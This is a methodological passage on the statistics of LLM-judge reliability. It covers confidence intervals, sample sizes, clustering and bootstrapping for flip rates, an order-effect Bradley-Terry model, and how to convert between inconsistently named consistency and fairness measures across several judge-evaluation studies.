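The ranking of judges changed under a second policy with a different structure. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the highest under the second, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 0.5%. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the original test, Gemini 3 Flash's excess flip rate on readable verdicts was 3.2% instead of 7.6%, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

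## How many items does a reliable figure need?

The 20% flip rate in the first 200-pair table is exact for those 200 pairs. But researchers usually want to know how often the judge would flip on other pairs of the same kind, and the 200 pairs are only a sample of those. Another 200 could easily have given 17% or 23%.

### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The simplest version is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of pairs. For 40 flips in 200 pairs, the interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5%. This formula works badly when flips are rare. Two flips in 200 pairs give an interval from −0.4% to 2.4%, and no flips give an interval of zero width.

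The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate r. It keeps every r that satisfies

|p − r| ≤ z × √(r(1 − r)/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for r gives the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 15.0% to 26.1% for 40 flips in 200, and 0.3% to 3.6% for two flips in 200. The second interval no longer includes negative rates, which are impossible.

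To plan a study, a researcher can turn the simple formula around. For a margin of d either side of the rate, the number of independent pairs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

| Expected flip rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |

At a 20% rate, a margin of three points takes about 680 pairs. Cutting the margin to a third takes nine times as many.

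### Telling two judges apart

Suppose one judge flips on 15% of pairs and another on 20%. A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. If each judge sees its own set of pairs, the number needed per judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

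If both judges see the same pairs, the items on which they behave alike cancel out, and only those that one judge flips and the other doesn't affect the comparison. The bracket in the formula becomes b + c − (b − c)², where b and c are the shares of items that only the first and only the second judge flips. This is also the information that McNemar's test uses. The number of pairs then depends on how often both judges flip on the same item:

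| Both judges flip | Only one flips | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (unrelated flips) | 29% | 900 |
| 6% | 23% | 710 |
| 10% | 15% | 460 |
| 15% (the most possible) | 5% | 150 |

Even in the first row, the study needs 900 pairs in total instead of 1,800. The further reductions come from items that are hard for both judges, such as pairs of very similar answers. These reductions may be small for paraphrases, because Weng and colleagues found that different judges mostly flipped on different records. If two judges flipped on the same items less often than chance would predict, sharing items would take more than 900 pairs.

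*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a power calculation with a setting for this kind of shared difficulty. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters for large tables. Seventeen judges make 136 pairs, and even if all 17 had the same true flip rate, about seven pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level without this correction.

Two judges can differ in consistency even when their separate intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose the two judges above see the same 600 pairs and flip on 20% and 15% of them. Their Wilson intervals are 17.0% to 23.4% and 12.4% to 18.1%, which overlap. But if both judges flip on the same 60 pairs (10%), the interval for the difference in their flip rates is 1.9 to 8.1 percentage points, so the first judge is clearly less consistent.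 Ayyagari warns that, for the same reason, checking for overlap produces too many ties between models on a leaderboard.

### When nothing flips

If a judge doesn't flip on any of 100 pairs, its true flip rate could still be about 3%. A judge with a flip rate of r has a (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ chance of not flipping on any of 100 independent pairs, and that chance falls to 5% when r is 2.95%. For n pairs without a flip, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that a flip rate is below 1% takes about 300 pairs without a flip. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7% for 100 pairs because it is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

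The same reasoning applies to repeated runs on a single item. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but notes that an answer with no wins in five runs could still have a win probability of up to about 45%. A judge that picks between two answers at random would give the same verdict in all five runs on about 6% of items.

### Thirty pairs on one question

These calculations all assume that the pairs are independent, but in most benchmarks they aren't. Shi and colleagues compared 30 models with Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, which gave 2,400 pairs from only 80 questions. If a question is vague, or if every model gives much the same answer to it, the judge may flip on many of its 30 pairs.

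The usual correction is the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of pairs per question and ρ is the correlation between flips on two pairs from the same question. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. With 30 pairs per question and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 2,400 pairs are worth about 615.

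At GPT-4's flip rate of 18% in this study, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true flip rates of individual questions vary around 18% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The 0.1 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The pairs would be equivalent to 980 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05, but only about 250 at 0.3.

| Questions × pairs per question | Pairs | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 |
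|---|---|---|
| 80 × 30 | 2,400 | 615 |
| 80 × 60 | 4,800 | 696 |
| 160 × 30 | 4,800 | 1,231 |
| 800 × 3 | 2,400 | 2,000 |

Doubling the number of questions doubles the information, but using twice as many models adds very little. With 80 questions and ρ = 0.1, the set cannot provide more information than 800 independent pairs, however many models are included.

Pairs can also share a model. Each of the 30 models appears in 80 pairs, and Vicuna-13B's answers appear in all 2,400. If the aim is to predict flip rates for models outside the study, the 30 models are also a small sample.

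Paraphrases and repeated runs of a question cause the same problem because they aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one cluster. *evalci* does the same for repeated samples, following Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Clustered by question, the 1,450 verdicts per judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?* come from a sample of 29 questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

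### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap is a way to get an interval without estimating ρ or finding a formula for each measure. It treats the questions in the study as a stand-in for all the questions the researcher might have used. For 80 questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 80 questions at random from the 80, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear two or three times, and about a third won't appear at all.
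2. For each drawn question, take all its pairs, with the verdicts from both orders. A question drawn twice contributes its pairs twice.
3. Calculate the measure from scratch on this new set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Drawing individual pairs in step 1 would break up the questions and give an interval that is too narrow.

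For a flip rate or preference fairness (PF), the researcher only has to recount the flips in step 3. For kappa, the researcher has to recalculate both the agreement and the label shares, because chance agreement also varies from sample to sample. Some samples may contain only one label, which leaves kappa undefined, and the researcher should report how often this happens.

The two 200-pair tables show how much the measures can differ in precision. The intervals below treat the pairs as independent and come from standard formulas, which a bootstrap would roughly match:

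| Measure | Balanced table | Lopsided table |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) |
| PF | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71) | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.39) |

In the lopsided table, the same 200 pairs are enough to show that the judge favors the first slot, but too few to distinguish a kappa near zero from a moderate one.

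For a rank correlation between two leaderboards, the researcher takes each draw of questions, recalculates every system's average in both runs, ranks the systems again and correlates the two rankings. The set of systems stays fixed. To compare two judges, the researcher uses the same drawn questions for both and records the difference between their figures for each draw, which keeps the advantage of shared items.

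### More items or more runs?

Running the judge again on the same items costs about as much as running it on new ones, but it usually provides less information. The design effect also measures this loss, with runs per pair in place of pairs per question. Suppose a judge compares 200 independent pairs in both orders, repeats this five times, and flips on 20% of the 1,000 comparisons. If every pair has the same 20% chance of flipping, the comparisons are as informative as 1,000 separate pairs. If the judge always flips on the same 40 pairs and never on the others, the extra runs add nothing to the original 200. If the correlation between two runs on the same pair is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the comparisons are as informative as 1,000/3, or about 333, separate pairs.

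Judges with little noise, such as Qwen 3 8B, are close to the second case and need more items.

Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring noise. They are also the only way to find out how the judge treats a particular item, such as when a company wants to know whether a disputed verdict would be the same on another run. If new items need human labels, another run may be much cheaper than another item.

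### Which places on a leaderboard are settled?

Ayyagari also measured how much items and runs each contribute to the uncertainty of the four judges' rankings. The question was how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on a ten-model leaderboard could be reliably ordered from the data.

The study used a two-level bootstrap. It drew prompts with replacement, using the same prompts for both neighbouring models, and then drew one of the ten judge runs for each, because most leaderboards run the judge only once. It repeated this 20,000 times and called two neighbours indistinguishable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the repetitions. To separate the two sources of uncertainty, Ayyagari also ran one version that varied only the prompts and another that varied only the runs.

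| Benchmark and judge | Prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
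| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Between two and seven of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were indistinguishable, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Letting the runs vary as well as the prompts added at most one pair, because judge noise mostly affected pairs that the choice of prompts had already made indistinguishable. A judge with no noise would still have left five to seven of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard indistinguishable. Adding prompts would therefore make these rankings more precise than adding runs would.

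Some pairs of models are too close to rank with any realistic number of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 0.396 against the fixed opponent, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.393. If the two models got different results on 30% of prompts, detecting a gap of 0.003 with 80% power would take about 260,000 prompts, and the benchmark has 805. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the two in the opposite order in four of its ten runs. Ayyagari advises reporting such models as tied, which seems right, although "tied" here means only that the data don't show which is better.

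The counts also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. Ten models of very different ability would produce fewer ties, as Ayyagari notes.

The same study's flip rates are much more precise than its rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 4.94% on Arena-Hard has a margin of about half a point, given 5,000 comparisons, ten per prompt, and a correlation of 0.1. Ayyagari recommends publishing intervals for flip rates but doesn't give any for these.

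### What does "0.82 ± 0.15" mean?

Shi and colleagues report GPT-4's position consistency (PC) on MT-Bench as 0.82 ± 0.15 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's as 0.82 ± 0.14, but they never define the "±". A reader could easily take it for a margin of error and conclude that GPT-4's true consistency might be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97.

The fit statistics in the paper's regression tables imply 3,360 data points for MT-Bench, which is 14 judges × 30 models × 8 tasks. Each data point would then be one judge's PC for one model on one ten-question task. The "±" is therefore most likely the standard deviation of PC across these data points.

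Cells that small vary a lot by chance. If GPT-4 had exactly the same chance of being consistent on every pair, its PC across cells would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 10) = 0.12

The published spread is 0.15, so chance would produce most of it. The rest corresponds to real differences of about 0.09 between cells. By the same calculation, chance explains more than half of the variance for 13 of the 15 judges in the main comparison. The spread is therefore fairly weak evidence of how much a judge's consistency depends on the task, and it doesn't directly measure how precise the average is.

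The margin of error for GPT-4's 0.82 would be about ±0.015 if the 2,400 pairs were independent, and about ±0.03 if they carry only as much information as 615 independent pairs. Both are far smaller than the reported ±0.15. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored 0.76 ± 0.18, is probably real, although it looks meaningless if the "±" is read as a margin of error.

The study's repetition stability scores are less reliable. They come from a small sample of 192 different prompts per judge on MT-Bench, drawn from 24 questions. Even if all 192 were independent, a repeat flip rate of 20% would have a margin of about four points. The swap and repeat flip rates differ by two points for Mistral-Small-24B and four for o1-mini, which could easily be sampling error.

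### Is a whole benchmark a sample?

Norman and colleagues give no intervals for their agreement figures because they consider them "population statistics computed over the full benchmark", not estimates from a sample. They describe their flip rates as point estimates.

The argument holds only if someone wants to know how often a judge agreed with the human labels on these 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The published figure answers that question, and its only uncertainty comes from noise between runs. But Norman and colleagues use their results to recommend how developers should check judges before deploying them, and those judges will be used on other questions. For that purpose, MT-Bench is a small sample, with only 80 questions. Norman and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere, where they call for future work that treats items as random effects, meaning as a sample, so that researchers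 can work out how many they need.

JudgeBench has only 350 items, and Wilson intervals for its flip rates are wide. These treat each item as one flip or non-flip, so averaging over several runs could make them somewhat narrower:

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.020 | 0.010 to 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.012 to 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.085 | 0.061 to 0.120 |
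| GPT-oss 120B | 0.115 | 0.085 to 0.152 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.380 | 0.331 to 0.432 |

The data support the broad ranking but don't settle which of the first two judges is more consistent. Both judges flip less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues take as a sign that some current systems are more stable on harder items. But Claude Opus 4.6's flip rate is 0.038 on MT-Bench and 0.022 on JudgeBench, and with each item counted as one flip or non-flip, that difference has a p-value of about 0.07 even if the MT-Bench comparisons are independent. Clustering by question would weaken the evidence further.

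## Why do figures from different studies disagree, and which can be converted?

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is the only judge whose swap flip rate is available from both Shi and colleagues and Norman and colleagues. Both teams used MT-Bench, but the judge changed its verdict on 20% of pairs in the first study and on 7.7% in the second. Each team also used another benchmark, which produced two more figures:

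| Llama 3.3 70B | Shi, MT-Bench | Shi, DevBench | Norman, MT-Bench | Norman, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap flip rate | 20% | 11% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Implied repeat flip rate | 8% | 2% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Difference | 12 points | 9 points | 3.1 points | 14.5 points |
| Pairs | 2,400 | 1,120 | 2,391 | 350 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs per order | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

### What separates the two MT-Bench figures?

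The studies' different averaging methods do not explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues calculated position consistency (PC) for each opponent and task and then averaged the results, while Norman and colleagues calculated it over all items at once. The two methods can give different figures when the groups differ in size. On MT-Bench, every group had ten questions and Llama 3.3 70B returned almost no unreadable verdicts, so both methods would give the same figure.

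Noise accounts for 3.4 of the 12.3 points between the two swap flip rates, because the judge's repeat flip rate was about 8% at temperature 1 and 4.6% at temperature 0. The other 9 points are harder to assign. Temperature may explain some of them too, because a temperature of 0 can strengthen or hide an order effect.

The papers don't let a reader separate the remaining differences:

- **Runs per order.** Norman and colleagues ran each item five times. If they took majority verdicts, that would have lowered their flip rate.
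- **Ties.** Their judges could declare a tie on MT-Bench. Shi and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of whether theirs could.
- **Prompts.** Shi and colleagues kept MT-Bench's own prompt, which asks for reasons with the verdict. Norman and colleagues used a single template of their own for every benchmark.
- **Pairs.** One study compared 30 models with Vicuna-13B, including two other sizes of Vicuna. The other used pairs that people had already labelled, and its authors don't list the models that wrote them.

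The choice of pairs seems to matter a lot. The flip rate on JudgeBench was more than triple the rate in Norman's MT-Bench test, with the same judge, temperature and number of runs. That increase of 17.6 points is larger than the gap between the two studies. The pairs don't account for all of it, though, because the judge's task also changed from picking the answer people prefer to picking the correct one.

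### How close the two answers are

A judge flips more often when it has little reason to prefer either answer. The clearest evidence comes from SAGE's hard set, in which one model wrote all the answers. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a set not sorted by difficulty.

The study measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. Position consistency (PC) formed a U shape when plotted against the win rate, lowest near 50% and rising towards both ends. Each judge showed this pattern.

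In their regression on MT-Bench, removing the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by 15.6 units, and removing the judge's identity increased it by 15.4. Removing the task type added only 1.5, and removing answer length added less than 0.1. So how close the answers were in quality mattered about as much as which of 14 models judged them. On DevBench the judge mattered far more than the quality gap (84.8 against 13.1), partly because some judges did very badly there. These figures probably overstate the effect of the gap, because flipped pairs also lower the measured gap.

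In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven language models compare pairs of translations on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, with ties allowed. For translations from English to Chinese, average PC was between 65.6% and 67.4%, depending on the criterion. The researchers called a pair easy if all three human annotators had given the same label and hard if only two had. The models agreed with people less often on hard pairs, by 14.2 percentage points for faithfulness, but their PC didn't fall systematically, and for some models it was higher.

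This doesn't necessarily contradict the other findings, because human agreement and closeness are different measures. Three annotators can all notice a small mistake that the judge misses, so the pair is easy for them but close for the judge. They can also agree that two translations are equally good, and if such pairs count as easy, the easy group includes some of the closest pairs. The gap the judge responds to should predict flips, and human agreement only approximates that gap.

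### A model with an order effect

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, gives each answer a score. The difference between the scores of X and Y is the log-odds that X wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that X wins divided by the chance that it loses. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the model with a term for the order of presentation. If b is the judge's preference for the first slot, then:

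- Log-odds that X wins when shown first = gap + b
- Log-odds that X wins when shown second = gap − b

For a judge with b = 0.5, the model predicts:

| Quality gap | X wins when first | X wins when second | Swap flip rate | Preference fairness (PF) | Share of flips to the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 53% | −0.24 | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 42% | −0.20 | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 23% | −0.11 | 73% |
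| 3 | 97% | 92% | 10% | −0.05 | 73% |

The judge is the same in every row, but its flip rate ranges from 53% to 10%. A benchmark's overall rate is a weighted average of these rows, so close pairs can account for most of the flips even if they are few. If 80% of the pairs have a gap of 3 and 20% have a gap of 0, the flip rate is about 19%, and the close pairs account for more than half of the flips. Reversing the proportions raises the rate to 44%.

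PF also shrinks as the gap grows, which fits what Shi and colleagues saw in individual judges. Claude and Gemini Pro models became fairer as the gap widened, while the PF of GPT models stayed near zero throughout, as it would for a judge with a small b.

The last column stays constant for a simple reason. If X wins with probability p when shown first and q when shown second, a flip towards the first slot has probability p(1 − q) and a flip towards the second has probability q(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

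[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] = e^(gap + b) / e^(gap − b) = e^(2b)

The gap cancels out, so flips towards the first slot outnumber flips towards the second by the same ratio on every pair. With b = 0.5 that ratio is e, or about 2.7 to 1. It follows that a researcher can estimate b from the two flip counts alone:

b = ½ × ln(pcn / rcn)

For the first 200-pair table, which had 28 primacy flips and 12 recency flips, b is ½ × ln(28/12) = 0.42. Shi and colleagues criticised the inconsistent primacy rate (ipr), the share of flips that go to the first slot, because it excludes stable pairs. In this model, excluding them makes ipr comparable between benchmarks with easy and difficult pairs.

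The results for Llama 3.3 70B seem to support this, but those for other judges don't. Llama's flip rate was 20% on MT-Bench and 11% on DevBench, but its PC and PF imply an ipr of about 0.63 and 0.64, which correspond to b = 0.26 and b = 0.28. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's ipr was about 0.47 on MT-Bench and 0.04 on DevBench, so its order effect depended on the task.

A single b is too simple for Llama 3.3 70B as well. A constant b of 0.26 could raise the flip rate at most 1.7 points above noise, even if every pair were evenly matched, but the repeat runs on MT-Bench showed a 12-point difference. Order must therefore have strongly affected many pairs, favouring the first slot in some and the second in others, with most of the effect cancelling out in the average. The 12-point figure comes from a small sample, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

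### What DIAL estimates

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit the order-effect model to real judges in *DIAL*. They collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 language models on three benchmarks with human preferences, showing each comparison in both orders. For each judge, they estimate one value of b and a score for each competing system. They then look for preferences the judges share and adjust those towards a small set of human comparisons.

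Estimating b takes less data than one might expect. First, a chain of comparisons must link every system to every other. Second, the data must contain something that separates order from quality, and the simplest example is a pair shown in both orders. A loop of single comparisons can also work. Suppose A appears first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The three log-odds are:

- A against B: A's score − B's score + b
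- B against C: B's score − C's score + b
- C against A: C's score − A's score + b

Adding them cancels all the scores and leaves 3b, although the judge never saw any pair twice. In Ayyagari's main study, by contrast, GPT-4's answer always came first and the ten other models were never compared with each other. That design contains no loops, so a judge's preference for the first slot would look exactly like a higher score for GPT-4.

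These conditions guarantee only that, with unlimited data, one value of b fits best. A precise estimate still requires many comparisons, and the fit can fail if one system wins every time.

The advantage is clearest when the order is unbalanced. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges and swapped only 5% of the comparisons. A model that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the models with a term for b remained stable.

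Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the win rates is a simpler remedy, but it removes only part of the order effect. Suppose the gap is 2 in X's favour and the judge's order effect, b, is also 2, which is very large. X wins 98% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, for an average of 74%. Without an order effect, X would win 88% of the time. Cai and colleagues prove that, in this model, averaging always pulls win rates towards 50% but never changes which of two systems is ahead. Averaged win rates from two judges with different order effects therefore aren't on the same scale.

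DIAL is limited as a way to compare flip rates because it scores systems rather than individual answers, so it treats the gap between two systems as the same on every question. If the gap is really 0 on half the questions and 3 on the other half, a judge with b = 0.5 appears to have b = 0.37. The formula based on flip counts avoids this problem because it compares each pair with itself. Cai and colleagues also leave ties and more complex order effects for future work. Llama 3.3 70B's results suggest that order effects that vary between pairs are common enough to matter.

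### One name for different measures

Some published figures disagree only because the same word refers to different quantities:

| Name | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Verdicts that change after a swap (Norman and colleagues) | Repeated runs that differ from the most common verdict (*The Coin Flip Judge?*) |
| Consistency | Verdicts that survive a swap (Zheng and colleagues) | Verdicts that survive a second identical run (Ye and colleagues) |
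| Position bias | One minus the share that survives a swap (Zhao and colleagues) | Distance of the first slot's share from one half (Norman and colleagues) |
| Fairness | A signed score from −1 to +1 (Shi and colleagues) | The share of verdicts for each option (Gao and colleagues) |

The last row is easy to misread because the names are nearly identical. "Preference fairness" (PF) is a single number, while "position fairness" in FiRE is a set of three shares, for the first translation, the second translation and a tie, calculated over both orders. A judge with no lean and no ties would have shares of 50%, 50% and 0%.

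Without ties, the first slot's share converts directly to PF. With ties it doesn't, because a change between a tie and a win counts as much as a full reversal in PF, but only half as much in the difference between the two slots' shares.

Formulas can also mislead. Gao and colleagues' formula for position consistency gives the share of pairs for which the judge's output is the same before and after the swap. If the output is a slot letter, a judge that always picks the first translation would get a perfect score. Their text makes clear that the judge must prefer the same translation both times.

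Even one study can report consistency for different kinds of verdict. FiRE gives the overall verdict to the translation that wins more of the three criteria, breaking ties by faithfulness, then fluency, then style. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both kept 76.5% of these overall verdicts after a swap, compared with averages of 66% to 67% for single criteria across all seven models. Combining the criteria may have cancelled some flips, but these two models were also among the more consistent judges. Gao and colleagues asked again whenever a model returned an unreadable answer, so their figures have no missing verdicts, whereas Shi and colleagues count only valid verdicts.

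### Conversions for judges with two options

If a judge must choose between two answers, several measures follow from each other:

| Known | Wanted | Formula | First 200-pair table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap flip rate | PC | 1 − flip rate | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| PC and ipr | PF | (1 − PC) × (1 − 2 × ipr) | 0.20 × (1 − 1.40) = −0.08 |
| PC and PF | ipr | ½ × (1 − PF / (1 − PC)) | ½ × (1 + 0.40) = 0.70 |
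| PF | First-slot share | 0.5 − PF / 2 | 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54 |
| Swap flip rate | Adjusted kappa | 1 − 2 × flip rate | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 |

The formulas hold under four conditions:

1. The judge has no tie option.
2. Every pair has a readable verdict in both orders.
3. All the figures cover the same pairs and the same runs.
4. The figures come from pooled counts, or from averages that give every pair equal weight.

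The formula for ipr also requires at least one flip. The formulas for PF assume the scaling derived earlier, in which PF is the difference between the two flip counts divided by the number of pairs.

The fourth condition matters most for ipr. Suppose a judge flips on 10 of 100 pairs in one task, always towards the first slot, and on 50 of 100 pairs in another, evenly in both directions. PF is −0.10 in the first task and 0 in the second, so overall it is −0.05. Averaging the two tasks gives a PC of 0.70 and an ipr of 0.75, and the formula returns −0.15 instead of −0.05. The error arises because averaging ipr gives the 10 flips in the first task as much weight as the 50 in the second.

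If the judge had only two options, Shi and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench convert to a first-slot share of 0.525 and an adjusted kappa of 0.60. The formulas don't work for Norman and colleagues' figures for the same judge, because the published position bias is larger than half the flip rate.

### What the summary figures can't provide

Many conversions are impossible without the full table of verdicts, which has one row per run listing the question, the two answers, their order and the judge's choice.

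- **Cohen's kappa.** It depends on how often each answer wins, which neither the flip rate nor PF records. With a flip rate of 20% and a PF of −0.08, kappa could be anywhere from −0.09, if X wins every stable pair, to 0.60, if the stable pairs split evenly.
- **A different tie rule.** A strict flip rate of 25% could become a lenient rate of anything from 0% to 25%. The answer depends on how many of the changes were full reversals.
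- **The direction of a lean.** If a study publishes only the distance of the first-slot share from one half, nobody can tell whether the judge favours the first or the second answer.
- **The effect of order beyond noise.** One run in each order can't separate the two, so the table has to include repeated runs.
- **A fair comparison of two judges.** Two flip rates don't show whether the judges flipped on the same pairs, and the sampling error of the difference depends on that.
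- **The flip rate on a different mix of pairs.** Predicting it requires the flip rate for close pairs and for one-sided pairs separately, and therefore some measure of the gap for every pair.

If two studies used different pairs, their overall flip rates aren't directly comparable, even with the full tables. With both tables, a researcher could group the pairs by how close the answers are and compare the judges within each group, if both studies measured closeness the same way. Cai and colleagues have published their data. Norman and colleagues plan to release their verdicts, which would be enough to recalculate every measure in the conversion table.
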